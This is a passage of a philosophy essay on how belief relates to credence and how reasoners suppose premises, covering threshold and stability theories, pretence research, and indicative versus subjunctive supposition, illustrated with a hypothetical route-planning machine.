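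As Jackson explains, the two cases raise different problems for the Lockean. Many people think it is wrong to believe outright that a given lottery ticket will lose, which suggests that high credence is not enough for rational belief. But if the author may rationally believe that the whole book is true, high credence is not necessary either.

Lockeans often respond by giving up closure. This fits the arithmetic, since a long conjunction is less likely than its parts, but it limits what a planner can do with its beliefs. Suppose the planner has a credence of 0.95 that each of two roads is open, and that the two are independent. It believes that each road is open, but its credence that both are open is about 0.90, which is below its threshold for belief, so it does not believe that a route along both is open. To combine any two of its beliefs safely, the planner has to go back to the probabilities,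 so labelling them "believed" has saved it no work.

Another objection concerns blame rather than conjunctions. In an example that Jackson takes from Lara Buchak, someone steals your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. All you know about them is that men are, say, ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91, but it seems wrong to believe that he did. Buchak concludes that belief has a role in blame that high credence can't fill. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019), doubts this. If blame needs high confidence based on the right kind of evidence, it could rest on that confidence directly, and belief would be unnecessary. The case does count against a reader that uses only a number, since the number doesn't show what evidence it is based on.

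### Treating a proposition as true

According to Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, belief differs from high credence in how a person reasons. On their account, someone who believes p is automatically disposed to treat p as true in reasoning, though special circumstances can override this disposition. In a practical decision, treating p as true means evaluating the options by the same procedure one would use to evaluate them conditional on p.

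Their example is Renzo, who has to return a DVD before the shop closes. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop at the right station, and then he will also have to pay a $5 late fee. Renzo compares $3 with an average of $4.50 and takes the express. He has treated it as true that his ticket will work, although he isn't certain. If he also included a one in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject the ticket and he will have to buy another, he would have four possible situations to consider instead of two. The average costs would be $3.0003 for the express and $4.5002 for the other train, so he would still take the express.

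Both versions of Renzo act as if the ticket will work, but only the one with the shorter calculation treats that as true. A person could be more than confident enough in p to justify acting on it, and still allow in every calculation for the possibility that p is false. On the threshold view, this person believes p, but they lack what Ross and Schroeder consider essential to belief.

Staffel describes the same difference in terms of the possibility of error. Someone who relies on a belief in p has ruled out, for that piece of reasoning, that p is false. Someone who relies on a high credence carries this possibility along. In her example, you want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but have forgotten where the match is. You give New York and Boston a credence of 0.48 each and Los Angeles 0.04, and you think the chance of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in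 Los Angeles. The exact answer is

0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772.

If you believe outright that the match is in New York or Boston, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. The answer is slightly wrong, but easier to reach. The example also shows that one piece of reasoning can use both belief and credence, because you take for granted that the match is in one of the two cities while staying unsure which.

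The corresponding operation in the planner removes some alternatives from consideration before the calculation starts. Ross and Schroeder argue that this step has to be automatic. If a reasoner always had to work out first which possibilities it was safe to ignore, that calculation would itself either leave out some possibilities or have to cover them all.

They also argue that belief is not just credence above some threshold. Imagine a man, Quirin, who treats a proposition as true when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999. When his credence is higher than that but below 1, he treats the proposition as extremely probable and includes the tiny chance of error in his calculations. If belief were credence above a threshold, Quirin would still believe the proposition when his credence rose past 0.999999, though he would no longer be disposed to treat it as true. Quirin is odd, but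 an engineer could easily build a planner like him. The threshold reader, which checks whether credence is high enough, is therefore separate from the removal step, which drops the chance of error from the calculations, and finding one in a system does not guarantee that the other is there.

### Can a system believe what it never reasons from?

Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, argues that the removal step is not essential to belief. He imagines Numan, a creature much like a human except that a separate part of her brain does all her reasoning. Surgeons remove that part. Numan can still remember p, assert it when asked, feel surprise on discovering that it is false, and act on it in ways that require no reasoning. It is hard to deny that she still believes p, but she has no disposition to treat p as true in reasoning, because she can't reason.

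This is a persuasive refutation of the claim that every possible believer must have the disposition. Wimmer accepts that the case is unusual and that a weaker claim about normal believers may survive it. His argument is also persuasive partly because Numan believed p before the operation. A database that has only ever stored and displayed sentences has no such history, so her case gives us little reason to call it a believer. The case does show investigators that a system that fails a test by asserting p without drawing p's consequences may lack the belief, or may have the belief and be bad at reasoning.

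### Belief and stakes

The planner's cut-off for using the bridge depends on how bad a mistake would be, and some philosophers have proposed that the threshold for belief varies in the same way. Ross and Schroeder attribute this view to Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson, and (with some hesitation) Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. On this view, to believe p is to be confident enough in p that it is rational to act as if p were true in the choices relevant to you.

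Pairs of cases such as this one motivate a confidence threshold for belief that rises with the stakes. Hannah tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. When Sarah offers the almond butter sandwich to a guest without allergies, she seems to know which one it is. When the guest is a nephew who would die from eating peanuts, she doesn't seem to know, although her evidence is the same. A rising threshold can explain this because knowledge requires justified belief, and confidence high enough for belief in the first case is too low in the second.

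Ross and Schroeder object that the threshold moves for the wrong reasons. Suppose the planner has a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is open. When a wasted trip takes 40 minutes, the threshold for rationally using the bridge is two thirds, so the planner believes that the bridge is open. If a wasted trip instead takes 110 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the planner stops believing this, without learning anything new about the bridge. Ross and Schroeder think a fully rational agent's beliefs don't change in this way, a principle they call Stability. Their example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. It seems absurd that she should lose the belief when someone offers her the bet. On their account, she keeps the belief, but the danger overrides her disposition to rely on it.

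They have three further objections:

- **Correctness.** Someone who believes p is wrong if p is false. But a person with a credence of 0.99 in p can fairly say that they took no stand on p and allowed for the other outcome. Letting the threshold vary does nothing to answer this.
- **Sufficient evidence.** Take the claim that Salvador Dalí's moustache was once twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. No choice you face depends on it, so even a credence of zero is enough for acting as if it were true, and you would count as believing it. Weatherson's original theory avoided this result by also requiring a credence above 0.5. But then someone who gives a coin a 0.5005 chance of landing heads must believe that it will, if nothing depends on the toss.
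- **Consistency.** A person could have a credence of two thirds in each of three claims: that the number of hairs in the left half of Dalí's moustache is not divisible by three, that the number in the right half isn't either, and that at least one of the numbers is. If nothing depends on these claims, Weatherson's original theory has the person believe all three, though they can't all be true.

Weatherson (2024), in the book chapter *Belief*, accepts much of this. He now agrees that a credence can't be incorrect in the way a false belief is, and that his old theory made belief in irrelevant propositions too easy. He also no longer reduces belief to credence. But he rejects Stability. Suppose Stella still believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She also believes that if it is, the bet will win her a penny at no cost, so she should conclude that it will. She would like a penny, but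 she is right to refuse the bet. Weatherson finds it more plausible that she has lost the belief for now than that she rationally turns down something she wants and believes to be free.

This disagreement matters less for machines than it may seem. An engineer could have the planner store the entry "bridge open: settled" and ignore it whenever the stakes are very high. Ross and Schroeder would say the planner believes the bridge is open throughout, while Weatherson would say it stops believing this while the stakes are that high. They could agree about every operation in the planner and still disagree about whether "belief" refers to the stored entry or to its use.

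Weatherson's new theory also suggests a way to tell belief from high credence. If you believe p and are interested in a question, you are disposed to give the same answer for the same reasons whether or not someone adds "if p" to the question. The only exception is that p itself is one of your reasons only when the question leaves it out. Suppose a dispatcher asks the planner how long the noon delivery will take, and then how long it will take if the bridge is closed. A planner that believes the bridge is closed answers 20 minutes both times, by the same calculation. One with a credence of 0.3 in the closure answers 19 minutes and then 20. But a planner with a credence of 0.99 also answers 20 both times, because it would use the tunnel anyway. It differs from the believer only in having considered the bridge before answering the first question, so the experimenter has to look at how it reached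 that answer.

### Belief as a temporary credence of 1

The best remaining defence of the credence-first position treats belief as a credence of 1 that applies only in a given context. Staffel credits versions of this view to Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco. It fits closure, because if p and q both have probability 1, so does their conjunction. Someone thinking about the lottery treats every ticket as a possible winner, so they don't have a credence of 1 that any particular ticket will lose. The objection about correctness also loses its force, since a credence of 1 in p means a credence of 0 that p is false.

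However, people are more confident in some of their beliefs than in others, and would refuse to bet on most of them if the odds were bad enough. Jackson reports that defenders of the view reply that credence 1 is not the same as certainty and that credence is less closely tied to betting. Ross and Schroeder also object that a person with a credence of 1 in p could never stop treating p as true, even when the stakes were high. A credence that returns to its old value when the context changes can meet this objection, but then the reasoner needs a background credence, a temporary one, and something that switches between them. Ross and Schroeder's account requires nearly the same parts.

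The switch also takes a lot of computation. Ruling out Los Angeles in the tennis example raises the other two cities from 0.48 to 0.50, and in a larger problem every connected credence has to change. Clarke has proposed that people make these changes by conditionalizing on the possibilities they take seriously, although they have learned nothing new. Staffel calls this *pseudo-conditionalization* and argues that people can't be doing it, because exact conditionalization is generally too hard for them. It would be strange if a way of saving effort required so much of it. Kinney's *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* responds with a different model of how beliefs do this.

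One alternative that takes little computation is to round a high credence up to 1 and leave the other credences unchanged. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.96 in A, made up of 0.86 for A with B and 0.10 for A without B. After rounding, the two parts still add up to 0.96, when they should add up to 1. A system that rules out alternatives in this way will have slightly incoherent credences. This may explain some of the incoherence that researchers have found in language models' probabilities, although many other faults would produce the same pattern.

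### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to keep both the Lockean threshold and closure by looking at how well a high probability holds up against new evidence. His theory starts with a set X of possibilities that the reasoner keeps in play. X is stable if

P(X given E) > 1/2

for every piece of evidence E that has positive probability and is compatible with X. The reasoner believes whatever is true in every possibility in X. As a result, its beliefs are always consistent and closed under conjunction.

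A set X is stable if even its least likely member, w, is more probable than everything outside X put together, or if everything outside X has probability zero. X would lose the most probability from evidence that ruled out all its members except w and ruled out nothing outside X. The probability of X would then be P(w) / (P(w) + P(outside X)), which is above one half exactly when P(w) is greater than P(outside X).

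Suppose the tunnel can close as well as the bridge. The planner gives 0.6 to (a) both being open, 0.25 to (b) only the bridge being closed, 0.1 to (c) only the tunnel being closed, and 0.05 to (d) both being closed. Its credence that the bridge is closed is still 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3.

| Possibilities kept | Strongest resulting belief | Least likely one kept | Total probability excluded | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
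| a | Both are open | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| a, b | The tunnel is open | 0.25 | 0.15 | Yes |
| a, c | The bridge is open | 0.10 | 0.30 | No |
| a, b, c | At least one is open | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| a, b, c, d | None about the crossings | 0.05 | 0 | Yes |

If the planner learns that at least one crossing is closed, possibility (a) disappears. The probability that the tunnel is open falls from 0.85 to 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63, which is still more than half. The probability that the bridge is open falls from 0.7 to 0.25. The planner can therefore make "the tunnel is open" its strongest belief, but not "the bridge is open".

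If the planner keeps (a) and (b), it also satisfies the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.85, because the propositions true in both (a) and (b) are exactly those with a probability of at least 0.85. The threshold has to fit the particular probabilities, and more than one threshold may fit. A bold planner could keep only (a) and believe that both crossings are open on a credence of 0.6.

The stable sets in the table fit inside one another. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a set of slides on the theory, states a theorem that stable sets with probability below 1 always do. Its example has seven possibilities, with probabilities of 0.54, 0.342, 0.058, 0.03994, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.00006. The first two form a stable set, and so do the first four. The first three don't, because the third has a probability of 0.058, which is less than the 0.06 total for the four left out.

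The lottery has 1,000 possibilities, one for each ticket that could win, and each has a probability of 0.001. Leaving out any of them puts at least 0.001 outside the set, and no member of the set has more than 0.001. No proper subset of the tickets is stable, so the reasoner believes that some ticket will win but has no belief about which ones will lose. This resolves the paradox and preserves closure.

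But the result depends on how finely the reasoner divides the possibilities. Suppose the planner also keeps track of which ticket will win an unrelated 1,000-ticket lottery. Each of its four road possibilities splits into 1,000, and the least likely of the resulting 4,000 have a probability of 0.00005. Again no proper subset is stable, and the planner loses its belief that the tunnel is open, though it has learned nothing about the roads. Leitgeb's defenders can reply that belief is relative to the distinctions that matter for the question at hand. That preserves the belief that the tunnel is open, but it also means that a reasoner who distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "ticket 1 loses" may believe that ticket 1 will lose. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life.

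The theory also allows you to believe that Jake stole the phone, because 0.91 is greater than 0.09. Staffel (2016) argues that the extra constraints needed to exclude beliefs about lottery tickets and beliefs based purely on statistics would leave the theory with nothing to explain. She doubts that any formal theory that ignores what beliefs are about could handle both. Her criticism seems right if the theory is meant as a full account of rational belief. Checking stability before the removal step is still a useful safety check for a machine, because it shows whether the possibilities the machine keeps would stay more likely than not given any compatible evidence.

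### Which attitude comes first?

Jackson distinguishes three views of how belief and credence are related. Credence-first theories, such as the threshold view, treat credence as fundamental and derive belief from it. Belief-first theories derive credence from belief. On one version, a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed is just a belief that the probability of closure is 0.3. Dualists hold that people have both attitudes and that neither reduces to the other. Some philosophers, such as Richard Jeffrey, doubt that people have beliefs at all.

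These theories suggest different designs. A credence-first planner stores or computes numbers and calls some of them beliefs. A belief-first planner stores sentences such as "the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.3", and its route calculation has to extract the number from the sentence. The best-known objection to belief-first theories is that young children and animals seem to have degrees of confidence without a concept of probability. The original planner similarly multiplies journey times by c without representing any claim about probabilities. Belief-first theorists can reply that the planner therefore has no credences, but this would exclude a system whose numbers might pass every test of coherence, updating and choice.

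Dualists have to explain why anyone would need both attitudes. Belief seems redundant if it recommends the same action as credence, and credence seems the better guide if they differ. Ross and Schroeder answer that belief saves effort, as does Staffel. Ross and Schroeder accept that a reasoner with unlimited resources would not need belief, and that several of their arguments rest on facts about human limitations. So the case for dualism does not automatically apply to machines. But computers have limits too. With 20 roads that may each be open or closed, the planner faces 1,048,576 combinations, and treating ten of the roads as settled reduces that to 1,024.

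A dualist machine needs only one database. In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal defends dualism and also accepts Jonathan Weisberg's view that human belief and confidence draw on a single store, long-term memory. On Weisberg's account, how sure you are that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland depends on how easily the name comes to mind and how much related information comes with it, so memory doesn't need to record a degree of confidence. If machines work similarly, an investigator who finds a single store would still have to ask whether the system sometimes treats an item from it as settled and sometimes as merely likely.

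### Settling a question and reopening it

Staffel points out that people who merely accept a claim for the task at hand rule out alternatives, just as believers do. She distinguishes acceptance from belief by its origin, since people can accept a claim at will but can't form a belief that way. Supposition also rules out alternatives. So a planner that removes the bridge from its map might only be accepting or supposing a claim, and the removal alone can't show that it has a belief.

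Belief also involves a lasting commitment. Fogal describes believing p as treating the question whether p as settled and resisting further deliberation about it, whereas a person can be highly confident of p and still go on inquiring. A machine needs a lasting record to do this, and the record also makes it steadier than a threshold reader. If the planner's credence in the closure drifts between 0.94 and 0.96 as reports come in, a reader set at 0.95 will keep changing its verdict. A planner that has settled the question keeps its verdict and can stop spending time on every minor report.

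Such a planner would be dangerous if nothing could reopen the question, so it also needs a trigger for doing that. A report of a van driving across the bridge should reopen it, and so should a delivery for which a mistake would be disastrous. The trigger has to take little computation. Staffel notes that a reasoner can't decide which risks to ignore by calculating the expected utility of ignoring them, because that would bring back the work that belief was supposed to save. A practical system would have to rely on rougher signals, such as a direct conflict between a report and a stored record, or a potential loss above some fixed limit.

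The planner's next step depends on why the question is open again. If the stakes have risen, the planner can use its old credence for one decision and then go back to treating the bridge as closed. If a van has driven across, the planner has to revise the belief itself. It can't do this by conditionalization if it has set the probability of the closure to 1, because P(closed given e) is then also 1 for any evidence e with positive probability. To be able to revise the belief, the planner has to keep its earlier credence, or the evidence behind it, somewhere that the removal step doesn't erase.

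## Supposition: reasoning from a premise without accepting it

A planner that supposes the bridge is closed rules out the same routes as one that believes it, but it has to do so temporarily and without affecting the vans. To see what this takes, say the planner now believes that the bridge is open, and has concluded from this that van 6 will reach the hospital at 12:10. A dispatcher asks how long the noon delivery will take if the bridge is closed. The planner then

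1. opens a temporary context, here a working copy of its map and schedule;
2. inserts the premise that the bridge is closed;
3. removes whatever conflicts with the premise, which includes van 6's arrival time as well as the claim that the bridge is open;
4. infers that the delivery will go through the tunnel and take 20 minutes;
5. keeps these results away from the real vans and its permanent records;
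6. discharges the premise by discarding the copy;
7. keeps the conditional "if the bridge is closed, the noon delivery takes 20 minutes".

Each of these operations can fail on its own. Without the adjustment, the working copy has van 6 driving over a closed bridge. If the isolation fails, real vans start using the tunnel. A planner that drops the premise but records "the noon delivery takes 20 minutes", with no "if", has a false belief. With the "if" included, the conditional is an ordinary belief that the planner can store and use as soon as it receives a report of a real closure.

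In logic, a single rule discharges the premise and keeps the conditional. If q follows from some background claims together with p, then "if p, then q" follows from the background claims alone. Strohminger (2020), in *Book Symposium*, discusses Timothy Williamson's extension of this idea to other attitudes, which says that you should take the same attitude to "if A, C" as you take to C on the supposition that A. If a planner supposes that the bridge is closed and is 90 percent confident, under that supposition, that the delivery will be on time, it should be 90 percent confident in the conditional "if the bridge is closed, the delivery will be on time". Williamson calls this a heuristic. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, and philosophers call this way of assessing a conditional the Ramsey test.

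### A workspace next to the beliefs

One of the most detailed accounts of how people might carry out these operations came from research on children's pretend play. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, a child and an experimenter "filled" two toy cups with pretend tea. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back. When asked which cup was empty and which was full, all ten two-year-olds said the overturned cup was empty, although both had been empty throughout. The children had worked out a consequence of the premise that the cups held tea, which they didn't believe.

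Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, explain this by adding a third "box", the Possible World Box, to the usual two for beliefs and desires. "Box" is a metaphor for the role a representation plays. They think people also use the Possible World Box for planning and hypothetical reasoning. The premise "we are going to have a tea party" goes into it, along with everything the child believes except what conflicts with the premise. An "UpDater", the same mechanism that revises beliefs when a person learns something new, filters out the conflicting beliefs. The entries are in the same "code" as beliefs, so the ordinary inference mechanism can operate on them too. It produces the conclusion that the overturned cup is empty, just as it would if there had been real tea.

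Shared inference machinery would explain why people reason normally about things they are making up. Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out scenes. In a pretend fast food restaurant, the cashier charged $4.85, took $20 in play money and used ordinary arithmetic to give $15.15 in change.

Because the premise never enters the belief box, the students didn't believe that they were in a restaurant, and said so when asked. But something has to leave the workspace for the pretence to affect what anyone does. Nichols and Stich propose that the pretender forms conditional beliefs, such as "if p were the case, then q would be", where q is what the workspace contains. These beliefs combine with a real desire to behave roughly as one would if p were true. One student, pretending to have heard a burglar, picked up a real phone and dialled 911, but made sure that the call did not go through.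 She was acting on a conditional about burglars while keeping her beliefs about the actual police.

The theory explains the adjustment step least well. Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how the UpDater works, and that explaining it would mean solving the *frame problem*, the long-standing problem of how to determine which of a system's beliefs should change when one of them does. They reply that people need such a mechanism anyway in order to learn. Adjustment is easy for the planner, because deleting one link from a map changes every route that used it. In a system whose knowledge covers many unrelated subjects, it is probably the hardest operation on the list.

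People do not isolate their suppositions perfectly either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) calls this isolation "quarantining" and treats it as a norm that people sometimes break. Someone who has vividly imagined a tiger in the kitchen may hesitate to go in, and someone who has been imagining sheep may mistake a rock for a ram. A system can therefore be capable of supposition even if its suppositions leak a little into its behaviour.

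A system can also isolate a premise without a separate store. Nichols and Stich describe a rival family of theories in which a person predicts someone else's decision by adding an "imaginary belief" to the real ones, reaching a decision as usual, and diverting that decision before it can cause any action. The planner could similarly mark the bridge as closed on its only map, block all messages to the vans, find the same 20-minute answer, and then restore the map. This avoids copying the map, but a driver whose question got through during the calculation would receive a wrong answer. An investigator who finds no separate workspace in a system should therefore check whether it isolates its outputs instead.

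### Can beliefs do the work alone?

Langland-Hassan argues in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* that neither pretence nor hypothetical reasoning needs a third box. On his account, the child at the tea party has only ordinary beliefs and a desire to play. She believes that the game is to act in ways that would suit a real tea party, and that liquid runs out of a cup turned upside down. She infers that if there had been tea in both cups and the experimenter had overturned the green one, the green one would now be empty and the other full. Since she wants to play, she points accordingly. She never has to represent outright that a cup is full, so she has nothing to quarantine. A belief in a conditional contains its "if" clause without affirming it, much as a desire that it not rain contains the thought of rain without being a desire for rain.

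He treats hypothetical reasoning the same way. Someone who wonders what will happen if the Chicago Cubs win the World Series recalls that when a team wins, the players usually jump for joy, the fans cry and there is a parade. The Cubs are a baseball team, so if they win, there will probably be a parade.

Langland-Hassan's main argument is that a workspace for suppositions is either unnecessary or unhelpful. People who already have general beliefs about situations like p don't need one, because wanting to know what would happen if p is enough to retrieve those beliefs. If they have no such beliefs, placing p in a workspace adds nothing, because everything else in it is a copy of what they already believe. *Conditional Reasoning Part II*, a chapter of his later book on imagination, applies the same reasoning to the Ramsey test.

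This shows that a workspace adds no information, but it could still make information easier to use. The route planner has no general belief about what happens to noon deliveries when the bridge is closed. It has travel times for individual roads, and it works out the conditional by searching a map without the bridge. It could instead attach "if the bridge is closed" to every intermediate result. But then it would need a way to combine conditionals that share a premise and keep apart those that don't, which is also a form of isolation. Langland-Hassan considers a related worry, that the "if" clauses would become impossibly long as a game went on. He replies that each clause only needs to mention what matters for the next step, with the rest held in memory as beliefs about the game. He admits that picking out what matters is hard, but says ordinary inference has the same difficulty.

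Critics have also questioned whether the theory is simpler overall. Langland-Hassan's *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen* answers Neil Van Leeuwen's charge that the theory is "pennywise yet pound foolish", meaning that it posits fewer kinds of mental state but may add complexity elsewhere.

A more direct objection is that people can share a supposition without sharing any belief about it. Strohminger, in *Thinking About Supposition*, imagines asking three people to suppose that it rains tomorrow. Peter concludes that the baseball game will be delayed. Amy thinks it will go ahead anyway. Bence supposes that it will rain but concludes nothing. All three have done what they were asked, but they have made no judgment in common. Langland-Hassan might say that they share a question, such as "what will happen if it rains?" Strohminger doubts this, because Peter and Amy may be asking different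 questions and Bence may not be asking any.

The planner can be in Bence's position. If the dispatcher cancels the request after the planner has removed the bridge from its working copy but before it has searched for a route, the planner has inserted a premise without forming a new conditional. In a machine built like this, an engineer can identify the supposition as a state separate from any belief it leads to. Whether people have such a state is still disputed. The dispute is relevant to testing machines, because a system that gives the right conditional answer may have reasoned from a temporary premise or may have looked the conditional up.

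### Reasoning as if you believed it, with one exception

In Nichols and Stich's theory, the inference machinery processes a supposed premise much like a new belief. Swanson, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, finds versions of this idea in the work of Robert Stalnaker, James Joyce and Bas van Fraassen. On what he calls the standard analysis, to suppose p is to add p temporarily to what you accept and reason as you would if you believed it. Here "accept" covers suppositions as well as beliefs.

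Suppositions about the reasoner are a problem for the standard analysis. Someone can sensibly reason, "Suppose it's raining and I don't accept that it's raining. Then I won't look for my umbrella, and I'll get wet." But on the standard analysis, the person now accepts, for the sake of argument, that it is raining. They know that they have made this supposition, so they also accept that they accept it, which contradicts the second half of what they supposed.

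Swanson's amendment separates claims by the reasons for accepting them. The person accepts "it's raining" and "I don't accept that it's raining" in order to reason from them, but accepts "I accept that it's raining" because they have noticed what they are doing. The person can combine two claims in an inference only if they accept both for some common reason. Older beliefs remain available because one of their many purposes is to help the person reason from suppositions.

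These compartments can overlap. Suppose a friend takes it for granted that it's raining, and you go along with this for the sake of the conversation while privately supposing that it isn't. You can use your other beliefs in both lines of thought, but you can't combine the two claims about rain.

The planner faces the same problem when it has no record of a bridge closure and the dispatcher asks how long the noon delivery will take if the bridge is closed. The answer is 40 minutes, because the van would drive to the bridge and turn back. But if the planner predicts its own decision by consulting the working copy, where the closure is marked, it will send the imagined van through the tunnel and answer 20 minutes. To get this right, it has to keep facts about its own act of supposing out of the supposed situation.

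Swanson applies the amendment to a well-known puzzle for the Ramsey test, the sentence "If my business partner is cheating me, I'll never realize that he is". This sentence could easily be true, but someone who treated the "if" clause as news would have to reject the sentence, because getting the news would make them realise that their partner was cheating. Swanson's paper doesn't cover suppositions that contradict what the reasoner already accepts, so it explains what to exclude from the temporary context but doesn't help with the adjustment step.

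### Supposing that it is so, and supposing that it were

The right adjustment depends on the kind of supposition. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) illustrates this with a classic example. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. An indicative supposition ("didn't") calls for the opinions you would have if you learned that the premise was true. A subjunctive supposition ("hadn't") calls for your opinions about how things would be if some small miracle or outside intervention had made the premise true. These names are still used, although the grammar doesn't always match the distinction.

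The difference exists even for a system that has only all-or-nothing beliefs. Suppose the planner knows that exactly one of its two crossings is closed, but not which. If it supposes indicatively that the bridge is closed, it can conclude that the tunnel is open and the delivery will take 20 minutes. If it supposes instead that someone were to close the bridge, it has to consider each possibility separately. Nothing changes if the bridge is already closed, but if the tunnel is closed, closing the bridge too leaves no way across. So the planner can't conclude that the delivery would arrive at all.

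The indicative procedure here follows the AGM theory of belief revision, which makes the smallest change to the set of beliefs as a whole. The subjunctive one follows a theory known as KM update, which makes the smallest change to each possibility separately. (Both have the initials of their inventors.)

For a system with credences, the usual indicative rule is conditionalization, the same rule as for learning. The usual subjunctive rule is *imaging*, which David Lewis introduced in 1976. Each possible situation in which the supposition p is true keeps its probability. Each situation in which p is false passes its whole probability to the most similar situation in which p is true. A situation w in which p is true therefore ends up with

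P(w) + Σ P(v),

where the sum is over every situation v in which p is false and for which w is the most similar situation in which p is true.

For example, the chance of a storm is 0.2, and a barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and 0.1 if not. Anyone who supposes that the barometer is low should raise their credence in a storm, but not if they suppose that someone had set it low by hand, since setting a barometer doesn't affect the weather.

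| Situation | Original probability | Supposing the barometer is low | Supposing someone had set it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, low reading | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Storm, other reading | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| No storm, low reading | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| No storm, other reading | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Conditionalization deletes the two situations without a low reading and rescales the other two, so the probability of a storm becomes 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Imaging moves the 0.02 from a storm without a low reading to a storm with one, and the 0.72 from calm without a low reading to calm with one, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2.

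The result of imaging depends on which situations count as similar. The table assumes that the situation most like a calm day with a high reading is a calm day with a low one. Someone could instead argue, consistently with the imaging rule, that low readings normally come with storms, so the most similar situation with a low reading is a stormy one. Then the 0.72 would move to the stormy situation, and the probability of a storm would rise to 0.92.

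Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, fill this gap with a causal model. Such a model has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a probability for each event given its direct causes. The barometer model has one arrow, from storm to reading. For an indicative supposition, the reasoner keeps the arrows and conditionalizes on the low reading. For a subjunctive one, the reasoner deletes every arrow into the supposed event, sets the event to true and works out the consequences. Without the arrow from storm to reading, the low reading carries no information about the weather, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2.

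In one example, Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.005 and the alarm is fairly prone to false alarms. If she supposes that the alarm is ringing, her credence in a fire rises to 0.032, and her credence that the building will be evacuated rises from 0.16 to 0.98. If she supposes that a malfunction has set it off, her credence in an evacuation should still rise to 0.98, but her credence in a fire stays at 0.005. Both kinds of supposition change her credence in the effects of the supposed event, but only the first kind, called indicative, changes her credence in its causes.

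The same model handles *partial* supposition, in which a reasoner raises the probability of the premise without making it certain. If Alice supposes the alarm is 80 percent likely to be ringing, the probability of an evacuation is 0.786 under both kinds of supposition, but the probability of a fire is 0.025 if the supposition is indicative and 0.005 if it is subjunctive. The indicative results agree with Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. The subjunctive case had no standard rule, and Gebharter and colleagues propose theirs as a new one.

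Like imaging, their theory moves probability between situations, but it doesn't rely on similarity. In the barometer example, 20 percent of the probability of every situation, stormy or calm, would move to "storm, low reading" and 80 percent to "no storm, low reading". The totals match those in the table. The causal model determines the percentages, so a reasoner with a mistaken model will get the wrong answer. But plain imaging also requires causal knowledge, to judge which situations are similar.

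### Is supposition only conditional credence?

A system that already has credences may seem to need nothing more in order to suppose. Its opinion of q on the supposition that p would just be its conditional probability P(q given p). Thomas Bayes wrote of the probability of a second event "on the supposition the first happens". An engineer who accepted this view could leave out the temporary context and have the planner divide P(p and q) by P(p).

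Subjunctive supposition is enough to rule out the general claim. A second reasoner could have exactly the credences in the barometer table but think that low readings cause storms. When it supposes that someone had set the barometer low, it should give a storm a probability of 0.69, whereas the first reasoner should give it 0.2. The two agree on every probability and conditional probability, so their credences about storms and readings don't determine what they should conclude under a subjunctive supposition.

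Even for indicative supposition, conditional credence can conflict with the usual rules for supposing with all-or-nothing beliefs. Suppose the planner believes a claim if its credence in it is at least 0.8. Its credence in fog is 0.5, and its credence that the bridge is open is 0.7 given fog and 0.95 given clear weather. Its overall credence that the bridge is open is the average, 0.825, so it believes the bridge is open. If it then supposes that there is fog, AGM revision requires it to keep this belief, because fog is logically compatible with an open bridge. But its conditional credence is 0.7, which is too low for belief. Eva and colleagues show that if the planner's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, this conflict can arise only when the threshold for belief is above about 0.618. In this example, conditional credence seems the better guide, since fog is a reason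 to doubt that the bridge is open.

Proof by contradiction is a harder case for the defender. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, suppose that it equals a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and can be written as 2k. This gives b² = 2k², so b is also even. Then a and b have the common factor 2, which contradicts the supposition. The square root of 2 is therefore not a fraction.

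The premise of this proof is impossible, so a coherent reasoner gives it probability 0. The probability that a is even, given the premise, is then 0/0, which is undefined. Imaging also fails, because the premise is true in no possible situation. AGM revision yields the conclusion that a is even, but it also yields every other conclusion, including that a is odd. None of these rules reflects the way the proof works, where each line follows from earlier lines and the contradiction appears only at the end. The mathematician also discharges the premise differently, keeping its negation instead of a conditional.

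One reply is that real reasoners aren't perfectly coherent. A student who hasn't seen the proof may give the premise some positive probability, and then the conditional probability exists. But a teacher who has presented the proof many times is certain that the premise is false and can still suppose it. Another reply is to follow Karl Popper and treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. This works for possible premises with probability 0, such as a dart landing on one exact point. For a contradictory premise, Popper's theory gives every proposition a conditional probability of 1, so "a is even" and "a is odd" again get the same probability.

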